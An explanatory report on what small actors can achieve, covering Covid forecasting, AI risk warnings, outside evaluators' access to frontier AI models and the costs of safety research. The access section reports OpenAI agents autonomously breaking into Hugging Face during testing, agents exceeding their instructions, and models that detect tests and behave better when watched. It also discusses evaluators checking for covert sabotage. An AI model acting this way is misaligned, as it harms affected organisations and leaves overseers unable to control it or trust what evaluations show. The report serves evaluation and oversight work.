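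In Czechia, Kulveit could reach politicians directly. He helped design the contact tracing system in March 2020 and, later, a points system that adjusted restrictions according to risk. He also helped set up the scientific group that advised the government from March to June 2021. He estimated that about a fifth of the politicians, advisers and public intellectuals active on Czech social media followed his Facebook posts. Czechia did well in the first wave and very badly afterwards. When a reader credited him with the early success, he replied that he had had "little influence over the 1st wave". He attributed the later trouble partly to the health minister changing four times, with some ministers having little interest in outside advice. He also argued that official death tolls made Czechia look worse than its neighbours partly because it recorded deaths better. Confidentiality agreements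 prevent him from describing most of his advice, so outsiders cannot judge how much good it did.

### The $100,000 that never arrived

By June 2020 Epidemic Forecasting had estimates of how restrictions and winter would affect the virus, forecasters who could predict when governments would act, and a team to combine this work. Kulveit and Leech believe that with $100,000 to $500,000 in funding, it could have warned Western countries of later waves about three months ahead.

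A large funder offered money, but Oxford could not accept it in a way that would let the group hire forecasters in time. The group then tried to receive it through a charity, but the funder could not pay a charity it hadn't vetted, and it considered vetting too slow and costly for a grant of only $100,000. No funder from effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many of the group belonged, stepped in. An individual donor, Tim Telleen-Lawton, had paid for the start of the project, which suggests that one more willing donor might have been enough.

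It is less certain that the model would have worked. Mike Famulare, who modelled the disease for Washington State, argues in *my frustration with covid forecasting* that the best forecasts barely beat assuming that tomorrow would be like today, and that changes of direction were especially hard to predict. A second wave is such a change. In Epidemic Forecasting's favour, Brauner and colleagues had tested their model on countries it had not learned from, and its stated uncertainty remained reliable for up to two months. But those tests covered the first wave, and an autumn forecast would also have had to predict how governments and tired citizens would act. Even so, the attempt took few resources relative to what it might have achieved.

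Kulveit and Leech contrast this failure with the experience of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, to which the Gates Foundation had committed at least $400 million. White House officials cited IHME's forecasts at press conferences. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked its predictions of the next day's deaths. The true number should fall outside a 95% range about one time in twenty, but over four days around 1 April it fell outside the range in 51% to 76% of states. The April versions of IHME's model did better, largely because their ranges were much wider, but their central estimates did not improve.

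Small forecasters could be overconfident too. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) found that in New York State the prediction ranges from both IHME and YYG, a model by the lone data scientist Youyang Gu, were less accurate than stated. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of American deaths over a year and a half and found that a combined forecast was more accurate than any of the models in it. This comparison was possible because a university laboratory in Massachusetts, working with the CDC, ran a public archive of the forecasts.

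Readers of Kulveit and Leech's post raised the same problem of proof. One asked how the group knew that people who were "good at guessing numbers" had improved its model, and suggested that a cautious funder might reasonably prefer an institute with a long record to a new group with none. The reader was told that the forecasters had excellent public records and that later blood surveys had shown their estimates to be closer to reality than much published research. That may well be true, but the replies did not include the comparison. The restrictions study had extensive published checks, but the claim that the website once had the world's best infection estimates rests on the group's word.

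### Early in the right place

Kulveit and Leech most harshly judged their own community, the effective altruists and the overlapping "rationalists" who discuss reasoning and AI online. They thought it had been right about masks very early but had changed little in American policy, even though a major funder in the movement supported a health security centre with close links to federal agencies. One reader pointed out that the post cited as proof was a simple question that had drawn hardly any response, but others gave better examples from February and March. The community seems to have been ahead of the CDC on masks, though not ahead of Hong Kong.

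*Retrospective on the IDM COVID response* (Famulare, 2025) offers a good explanation for why being right was not enough. Knowing someone near an agency is of little use if the people who decide have not asked for advice. Famulare's team at the Institute for Disease Modeling worked closely with Washington State's health department, whose leaders wanted help and arranged legal agreements to share data within the first months. The CDC had organised its own group of outside modellers, but Famulare thought its main advocate was too junior to influence decisions. It took three months to agree on planning scenarios, while new data arrived every day. Famulare's team was well funded, with backing from the Gates Foundation, but its experience fits Kulveit's in Czechia, where his influence varied with the minister.

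### Warnings about AI

A Czech who believed Ludwig's advice could make a mask from a T-shirt and be a little safer, even if the prime minister disagreed. People who believe a warning about frontier models can't protect themselves in a similar way. Cancelling a subscription doesn't protect them if a model escapes its developer's control, and the models that frighten company staff are not on sale. For the warning to help, voters, employees or officials have to believe it and then change what a company does.

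Some AI risks allow private precautions. Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice, but a family can agree on a password or call back on a number it already has. People can install software updates promptly and use a second step when logging in, which matters more as models get better at finding flaws. A small consumer group that spreads this advice is doing much the same thing as Ludwig, and needs nobody's permission. But these precautions protect only what a person controls. Hugging Face's users could change their passwords after OpenAI's agents broke in, but they could not have secured the company's servers beforehand.

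Warnings about AI's larger risks have won attention more easily than action. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and may escape human control. The following month Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read it. *AI 2027* had warned against racing, but the AI plan that the administration published in July was titled "Winning the Race".

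In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Pollsters questioned them before the statement appeared, so the poll measured existing sympathy for the campaign's position, not whether the campaign changed anyone's mind. No frontier company stopped work in response, and the White House accord that several signed eleven months later contained no ban.

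The protest outside Anthropic on the day it went public in November 2026 had no visible effect on investors either, since the shares closed well above the offer price. Moving the share price was probably not the protesters' main aim, and a protest may recruit people or embarrass staff in ways nobody can measure within a month.

Experiments give better evidence about opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint that such warnings distract from present harms, which still worried people more than catastrophe did. But a change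 in survey answers doesn't show that the headlines would change how people vote.

Employees may be a more promising audience than the general public, because a company can ignore a petition more easily than the resignation of people it needs to train its next model. According to Mills, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are already worried, so another general warning would add little. They might need legal advice or a safe place to report a problem, and small groups can provide both. The dismissals at OpenAI are a reason to offer this help before anyone speaks out.

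The quickest official response to a warning in 2026 was the restriction of Claude Fable 5, which followed a demonstration by Amazon's researchers. Amazon is a large company, but its researchers presented a specific finding about a named model, which officials could check more readily than a forecast of catastrophe. The researchers also needed nothing more specialized than a model that was already on sale.

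## Access to frontier models: from rate-limited testing to evaluators inside the companies

Amazon's researchers tested a model that was already on sale. Many other AI safety questions are about models that a company uses only internally, or how those models were trained, and outsiders need the company's permission to study either. Until autumn 2026, that permission usually covered a short period of testing just before a release. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let small outside teams work inside the companies, though on quite different terms.

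### From asking questions to reading the files

Anyone who pays for a frontier model can test it, but safeguards limit what testers can learn. If a model won't explain how to make a virus more infectious, testers can't tell whether it is unable to or was trained to refuse. They can find out with a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse.

Fine-tuning means training a model a little more, on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities and behaviors that ordinary questions don't reveal. A tester with access to the model's internals can look at the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and sometimes change them. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, can show when a bad behavior first appeared. An evaluator with staff-level access can also read the company's records, examine how it monitors its own AI agents and ask engineers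 about their decisions.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Matching phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and yes-or-no statements about the company's own tests | "best practice" |
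| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internals | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of the company's tests | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | "White-box": testers can see and change all the internals | Comprehensive, such as full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | "more innovative" processes |

Checkpoints and helpful-only models count as black-box access in this scheme because testers only query them. A company can therefore share something quite sensitive while giving only the shallowest kind of access.

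The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as three successive levels, but a company's lawyers could read them as alternatives. The company could then offer only question-and-answer testing of its most powerful model and argue that it had complied. The Code has no specific criteria for choosing between levels, but Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and use AL3 when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or its release depends on the results.

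The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code also gives more detail about the access a company's own evaluators should have, which can include the chain of thought and the model's internals. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that external evaluators should get whatever the in-house team used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wrote the piece with AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing.

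Its main reason is that models increasingly detect tests and may behave better as a result. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of o3, an OpenAI model. Removing passages suggesting it was being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only ask questions would have seen the better behavior without being able to check whether detecting the test had contributed to it.

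Reading a model's chain of thought doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview wrote about being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internals showed signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. The second figure is an estimate because it relies on an indirect method of reading the internals, but it is still a good reason to let outsiders use the same method.

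### Studying a model and working with it

Researchers who ask for access to a model may need very different things. Someone who studies whether the model deceives people may need access to its internals or permission to fine-tune it, but only for one project. Someone who wants the model to write code and run experiments needs months of access to the strongest version available, at a price they can afford, but may not need its internals.

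Companies have sometimes met the first need but not the second. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards to evaluate before release, but this did not give METR's staff access to the model for their other work. In the summer of 2026, some safety researchers found that Fable 5's filters blocked work on cybersecurity or on training models, though others did similar work with little trouble. Security specialists could apply to Anthropic and OpenAI for looser restrictions on hacking-related requests, but there was no obvious equivalent for people studying AI itself.

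### Testing conditions in mid-2026

Even evaluators with special access had little time to use it. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers, and the AI company capped their usage, so they could reach the cap before finishing a large test.

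According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they tend to find only the obvious faults. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US government's testing centre, along with Apollo and METR, among the evaluators without enough time or access for rigorous work. A lack of official standing therefore does not fully explain why small nonprofits were short of access.

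Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies gave access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He blamed this for the short deadlines, limited connections and expensive tests. He is probably right about the deadlines and connections, which a company could improve whenever it chose, but the expense has other causes too. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a harder cybersecurity test would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Even if the AI companies cooperated fully, he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

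A model can change a good deal in the month before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version that never reaches the public. This gives companies a reasonable case for some haste, but it is an argument for letting evaluators follow the model through its development rather than giving them a week at the end.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Serious incidents can happen before that final week. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them for safety. Axios reported that the agents acted autonomously. An external evaluator due to receive the finished model would not yet have had access to it.

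This is the central example in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's staff may use a model for months before its release, and during that time the model might start running without permission or interfere with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to alerts. An evaluator can't learn about those procedures by questioning a model, and a model that recognises a test may give misleading answers.

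Apollo is right about the timing. It is harder to show that an embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with some of an employee's access, would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own employees had more access than an outside evaluator could expect, and the agents still got out. An outsider might have noticed a weakness that the staff had grown used to, but might just as easily have been working on something else at the time. Apollo also wanted to do this kind of work itself and had spent the previous two months preparing for it.

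A better argument for using outsiders is that the public has more reason to believe them. Apollo Research points out that an independent reviewer can examine sensitive training records and publish only the conclusion, which is more credible than the company's word and reveals less than publishing the records would. Apollo concedes that developers know their training runs far better than outsiders can. It thinks evaluators can make up for some of this by specialising in detecting deception and using what they learn at one company to evaluate others, but that requires access to more than one company.

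### How far outsiders could fall behind

Researchers who want to use AI for their own work have a different worry, the model access gap between what a company's staff and outsiders can use. A company might never release its best model, or might release it months late. It might add safeguards that block legitimate research, charge more than a nonprofit can pay, or keep its best methods for using the model private.

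The gap matters most if AI greatly speeds up software research, because a few months' delay would then put outsiders much further behind. Some figures based on the AI Futures Model, a forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, show how this could happen by comparing the speed of software research with its speed without AI.

| Forecast date | Speed-up for insiders | Speed-up for outsiders 3 months behind | Insiders' lead | Speed-up for outsiders 6 months behind | Insiders' lead |
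|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | 1.4 to 1 | about 1.5 times | 1.9 to 1 |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 9 to 1 | 3.3 times | 25 to 1 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 20 to 1 | 9 times | 190 to 1 |

In February 2029, for example, AI would make insiders' research 84 times faster, while outsiders using models three months older would work 9 times faster. The company's researchers would do in one week what equally skilled outsiders did in about nine, so an outside evaluator trying to check their work would fall further behind every week.

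These are forecasts, and nobody has observed anything like them. With the same three-month delay, insiders would lead by only 1.4 to 1 in June 2028, so the larger ratios depend on assuming that AI research will accelerate very sharply within the following year. Anyone who doubts that acceleration has much less reason to worry about a three-month delay.

The figures also describe software research, whereas many outsiders work on policy or on conceptual questions where AI may speed everyone up less, which would narrow the gap. And companies have released better models since the summer of 2026, when some people thought it plausible that the strongest models of the time would be the last to go on general sale. The fear has some basis, because some of the insiders Mills interviewed want to keep future models for internal use only.

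There is also a case against closing the gap. Wider access increases the risk of theft and misuse, and people who want AI development to pause may be glad when companies stop selling their strongest models. These concerns don't rule out giving access to a few carefully chosen groups, and three to five groups may be enough to get most of the benefit.

### Persuasion, policies and bargaining

The simplest remedy is to persuade a company's employees. Special access has usually come through individual employees or small teams, and an outside group can give a sympathetic employee a two-page case to share with colleagues. This takes few resources and can start at once, which suits small actors. But each request needs its own negotiation, and senior management may overrule an employee's promise. This approach also works poorly for groups whose work is meant to show that a company is reckless. They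 would instead need to convince legislators or the public that outside access is a check on the company's power.

A published access policy would make the process less personal. A company could state which groups it considers, what they must do to qualify and how long after its own staff they get access to a model. Outsiders would know what to ask for and could see if the company became less generous. The company could still change the policy, and it might publish a stricter one than it had followed informally, because a favour to one niche research group is hard to defend in writing. Even so, drafting a template policy is a good project for one researcher, and companies might find it easier to adopt a finished text than to act on a general request.

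Some groups might instead try to remove the companies' reasons for refusing, for example by improving their computer security. The events of 2026 suggest that those reasons are hard to predict. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview mainly to organisations that maintained important software or infrastructure, so an AI safety group would not have qualified however good its security was. In June, the US government's export controls made nationality the obstacle, which better security would not have removed either.

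Outsiders could also bargain for access by withholding a useful dataset or safety technique, or by buying computing power that the company wants to rent. Withholding safety work seems a bad idea, because it is hard to prove that a technique is valuable without revealing it, and if the company declines, its models are less safe than they would have been. It makes more sense for a group that already works with a company to ask for access that covers its other projects too.

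Another proposal was that companies create a role for near-employees, who would have company laptops and access to internal models but no shares. They would probably have to sign strict confidentiality agreements and could serve at only one company at a time. By autumn, two companies were trying versions of the proposal.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

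More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to publish the terms of their access. They said frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. They also asked each company to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagreed with each other or with the company's staff. The conditions were ready within a week of Altman's pledge, before either company had announced detailed terms.

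On the same day, Anthropic announced a different kind of partner: Accenture, a large consulting firm, which would test its models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture's ordinary business is helping companies and governments use AI. Under the letter's conditions, the public would need to know how much of that business involves Anthropic.

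Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thought the discussion was getting ahead of the science. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she pointed out that companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could check, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Embedded evaluators have to work out what to measure, while financial auditors can rely on accounting rules. A good score on a safety test may only mean that the model learned during training to pass the test.

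### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those its own risk assessment teams have. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

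Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to account publicly for the company's decisions without releasing sensitive information. The company also said that evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and the company decides what falls into them. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, gave customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

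The first results, from 5 November, show how much depends on these rules. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable, but in a study of AI R&D it applies to nearly everything an evaluator would want to show. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

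For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories in its October announcement. The assessment may have fallen under an earlier agreement. If so, METR's next reports should contain more evidence, and whether they do will be a fair test of the new terms in practice.

The access did allow METR to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An outsider who had seen only public documents could have suspected this, but would have had little evidence to challenge the company's account.

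In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building which also hosts some of them. The November review weakens this objection, because it suggests that METR will contradict Anthropic despite those ties. Gyges also made a more important objection, that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and neither the October terms nor the review changes that. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away when it dislikes their findings, because their authority comes from the state.

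### Four pilots at OpenAI

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models.

| Evaluator | Size or length | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
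| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| METR | One assessment, with a second agreed in outline | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, then its monitoring |
| Goodfire | Researchers working inside the company | Model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can query checkpoints and read records of what the model did. Goodfire's work looks more like a consultancy contract, as Mowshowitz remarked, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though it plans to publish some of them. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire had turned it down.

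Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Those people can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can ask for more. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

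Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because those are the models outsiders know least about. The board's committee, which has the power to act on a worrying result, will still receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

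Apollo's terms are more generous in some respects. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewards models for undermining their developers, and one on OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether monitors could detect the problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as essential to the agreement.

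These rights keep readers from thinking that an evaluator saw more than it did, but they don't replace the missing evidence. The rule about conversations also depends heavily on OpenAI's employees, who saw the company dismiss METR's technical contact a few weeks earlier.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced, but argued that four limited projects did not amount to the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says each evaluator gets the resources its assessment needs, which can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with engineers. It describes the agreements as a first phase and as fulfilling the White House accord, but does not mention Altman's pledge.

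Starting with defined projects is sensible, since a six-person team with access to everything might spend its first month learning its way around. But a defined project lets evaluators answer only the questions the company has agreed to, and the trouble at Hugging Face came from something OpenAI had not expected. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. If that assessment is also narrow, OpenAI will find it hard to attribute the limits to the newness of the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo announced its own pilot, warned that such work might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

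### What changed in the companies

Evaluators had argued for years that testing just before release was inadequate, and they had done much to show that closer work was possible. METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. One METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and, according to METR, found several new weaknesses. Four companies had shared non-public information with METR for its Frontier Risk Report, and Apollo had run joint experiments with OpenAI. Yet no company promised employee-like access until September, so the evaluators' arguments and earlier work can't explain the timing.

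The incidents explain the pledges better. The Hugging Face break-in came in July. From late August, according to Syzov, a new case of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. Cotra wrote that these incidents, along with faster progress in AI, had persuaded some researchers and leaders in the industry that development should slow down soon. The pledges followed within weeks. Worried employees probably made them easier to give, but most of that argument was private, and the employees' influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents that worried them.

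Government pressure seems to have mattered more later. A congressional committee met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on 15 September, three days after Altman's pledge, and the companies signed the White House accord two weeks after that. Neither the meeting nor the accord could have prompted the original promises, though executives may have expected both. But OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four agreements, and might have moved more slowly without it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look trustworthy, because it was about to sell shares to the public.

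The small groups' earlier work mostly influenced which evaluators got access and on what terms. When the companies suddenly wanted independent evaluators, METR and Apollo already had the staff, the methods and some of the companies' trust, which a new group could not have acquired in a month. Like the Seattle researchers with their stored swabs, METR and Apollo were ready early, but they still needed the companies' consent. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

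## Compute: what a small budget buys

OpenAI has agreed to pay for the computing power that Transluce uses inside the company. Most safety researchers have to buy their own compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, run or test AI models. They compete for it with the companies they study. An academic who needs chips for a fortnight is a short-term customer, and even those companies pay extra for short-term contracts when they need compute quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts.

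### What the work costs

A researcher might run a test on a model, repeat it until the result is trustworthy, alter the model, or train a new one from scratch. The cheapest of these jobs costs about as much as a takeaway meal, and the most expensive about as much as an airliner. Most of the prices below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site. The prices for altering a model come from Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026) and took effect on 17 July.

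| Work | Example | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test once | GAIA, in which an AI agent answers questions by searching and using tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| Running a test once | PaperBench, in which an agent replicates 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Repeating it | PaperBench, eight times | about $76,000 |
| Repeating it | Nine tests on nine models, eight times each | about $320,000 |
| Altering a model | A small model, trained on 50 million tokens of examples | $22 |
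| Altering a model | A very large model, trained on the same amount | $330 |
| Training from scratch | A small scientific model, 12 hours on one chip | $30 |
| Training from scratch | A frontier model | $50 million to $100 million |

Tests of AI models were much cheaper to run when they were long lists of short questions, because researchers could drop most of the questions. In one case, they cut 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Newer tests give an agent a few long tasks, and the best known shortcut, using only tasks of medium difficulty, cuts the cost by 50% to about 70%. For PaperBench, the attempts cost about $400 a paper, and grading by a second model adds $66. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better score. On one test of web browsing, a $1,577 run completed 40% of the tasks, while a different model and setup completed 42% for $171.

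Agents are also inconsistent, so one run may be misleading. On a test in which agents handle customers' requests, an agent's success rate fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when it had to succeed all eight times on the same task. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would succeed all eight times less than 2% of the time. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and lucky on others, and a single run isn't enough to tell which tasks are which.

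Detecting rare misbehaviour takes even more runs. If a model sabotaged its work one time in 20, an evaluator would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would cost about $560,000 at PaperBench's price.

The low prices for altering a model come from Tinker, a service run by the AI company Thinking Machines, and are for a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Huynh, writing for Beam, a chip rental company that competes with Tinker, estimated that the small job would cost only $4.55 on a rented chip. Reinforcement learning costs more than you would expect from the table because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from, and Tinker raised its price for generated text by about half in July.

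As for training, the frontier figure is probably too low for the newest models, given how much their makers now spend on chips.

### Evaluators' rising bills

Evaluators could save money by stopping each test early, but a model that runs out of budget looks less capable than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing work that takes a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing work that takes an expert about 14 hours.

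AISI also found that an agent's costs rise roughly in line with the length of the job. Work that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Testing a better model therefore tends to cost more even if the price per token stays the same, because the evaluator has to give it longer tasks to find its limits. One exception was a set of medical questions, on which every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget.

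The longest tasks can now take a model weeks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes one 19-day, $2,600 attempt to rebuild a program. Epoch's public ranking gives each model three attempts at each of 30 tasks. If each of those 90 attempts cost $2,600, ranking one model would cost $234,000, though many are far cheaper. METR supported this work with a grant, but its own *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure new models late or skip some because its capacity is limited.

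Some costs have little to do with compute. Chris Canal's company, EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, which would need unpublished software flaws that cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model, and each flaw would lose much of its value as soon as someone published or fixed it. One frontier company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. Axios reported this suggestion about a week after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which may have made it less reassuring.

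### What $50 million would pay for

Fast Grants had paid out all its money, more than $50 million, by January 2022, according to Fortune (2023). A donor with the same sum for AI safety could compare it with the cost of a recent piece of research done mostly by AI.

HAWK is a method for signing digital documents, and it was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better way to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, which halved the effective length of its keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to break a key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break. The discovery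 took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage charges, and was supervised by one Anthropic researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

Fifty million dollars would pay 500 bills of that size, so a fund as small as Fast Grants could afford the compute for a great deal of expert-level AI work. It would probably get fewer than 500 discoveries, because the $100,000 was for a project that succeeded and left out the researcher's salary.

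The $100,000 also left out most of the checking. A second Mythos project, which improved an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, cost about the same and took the model a week. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was right. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because they could run it from start to finish. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a model is honest, so checking may take a larger share of the money in AI safety. Mythos Preview was also not on general sale when Anthropic did this work, so another group with $100,000 might not have been able to spend it on the model.

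Fast Grants' budget is 0.04% of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, cites the final prospectus for that figure. Anthropic (2026) put its receipts from the public offering at about $91.6 billion, which includes the initial $81 billion and the extra shares that the banks handling the sale bought. Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion in a private sale, bringing the total to $117.6 billion before fees.

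So a small fund can't influence Anthropic by matching its spending. The expensive short-term compute alone came to about $54 million a day, so Fast Grants' entire budget would have covered about 22 hours of it. The percentage doesn't measure how much good the money could do, because most of Anthropic's compute goes to building models and serving customers. Fast Grants could be important with $50 million for a few weeks in 2020 because the NIH had hardly begun to spend on the virus. A similar fund in AI safety would have to find experiments that the companies aren't paying for.

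### Ways to spend less

AI agents can reduce labour costs, which are the largest part of many small groups' budgets. In another of Epoch's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimated that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks, which would cost $12,000 to $102,000 at $150 an hour. The model may have seen the original program during training, though Epoch doubts that memorization explains its results overall.

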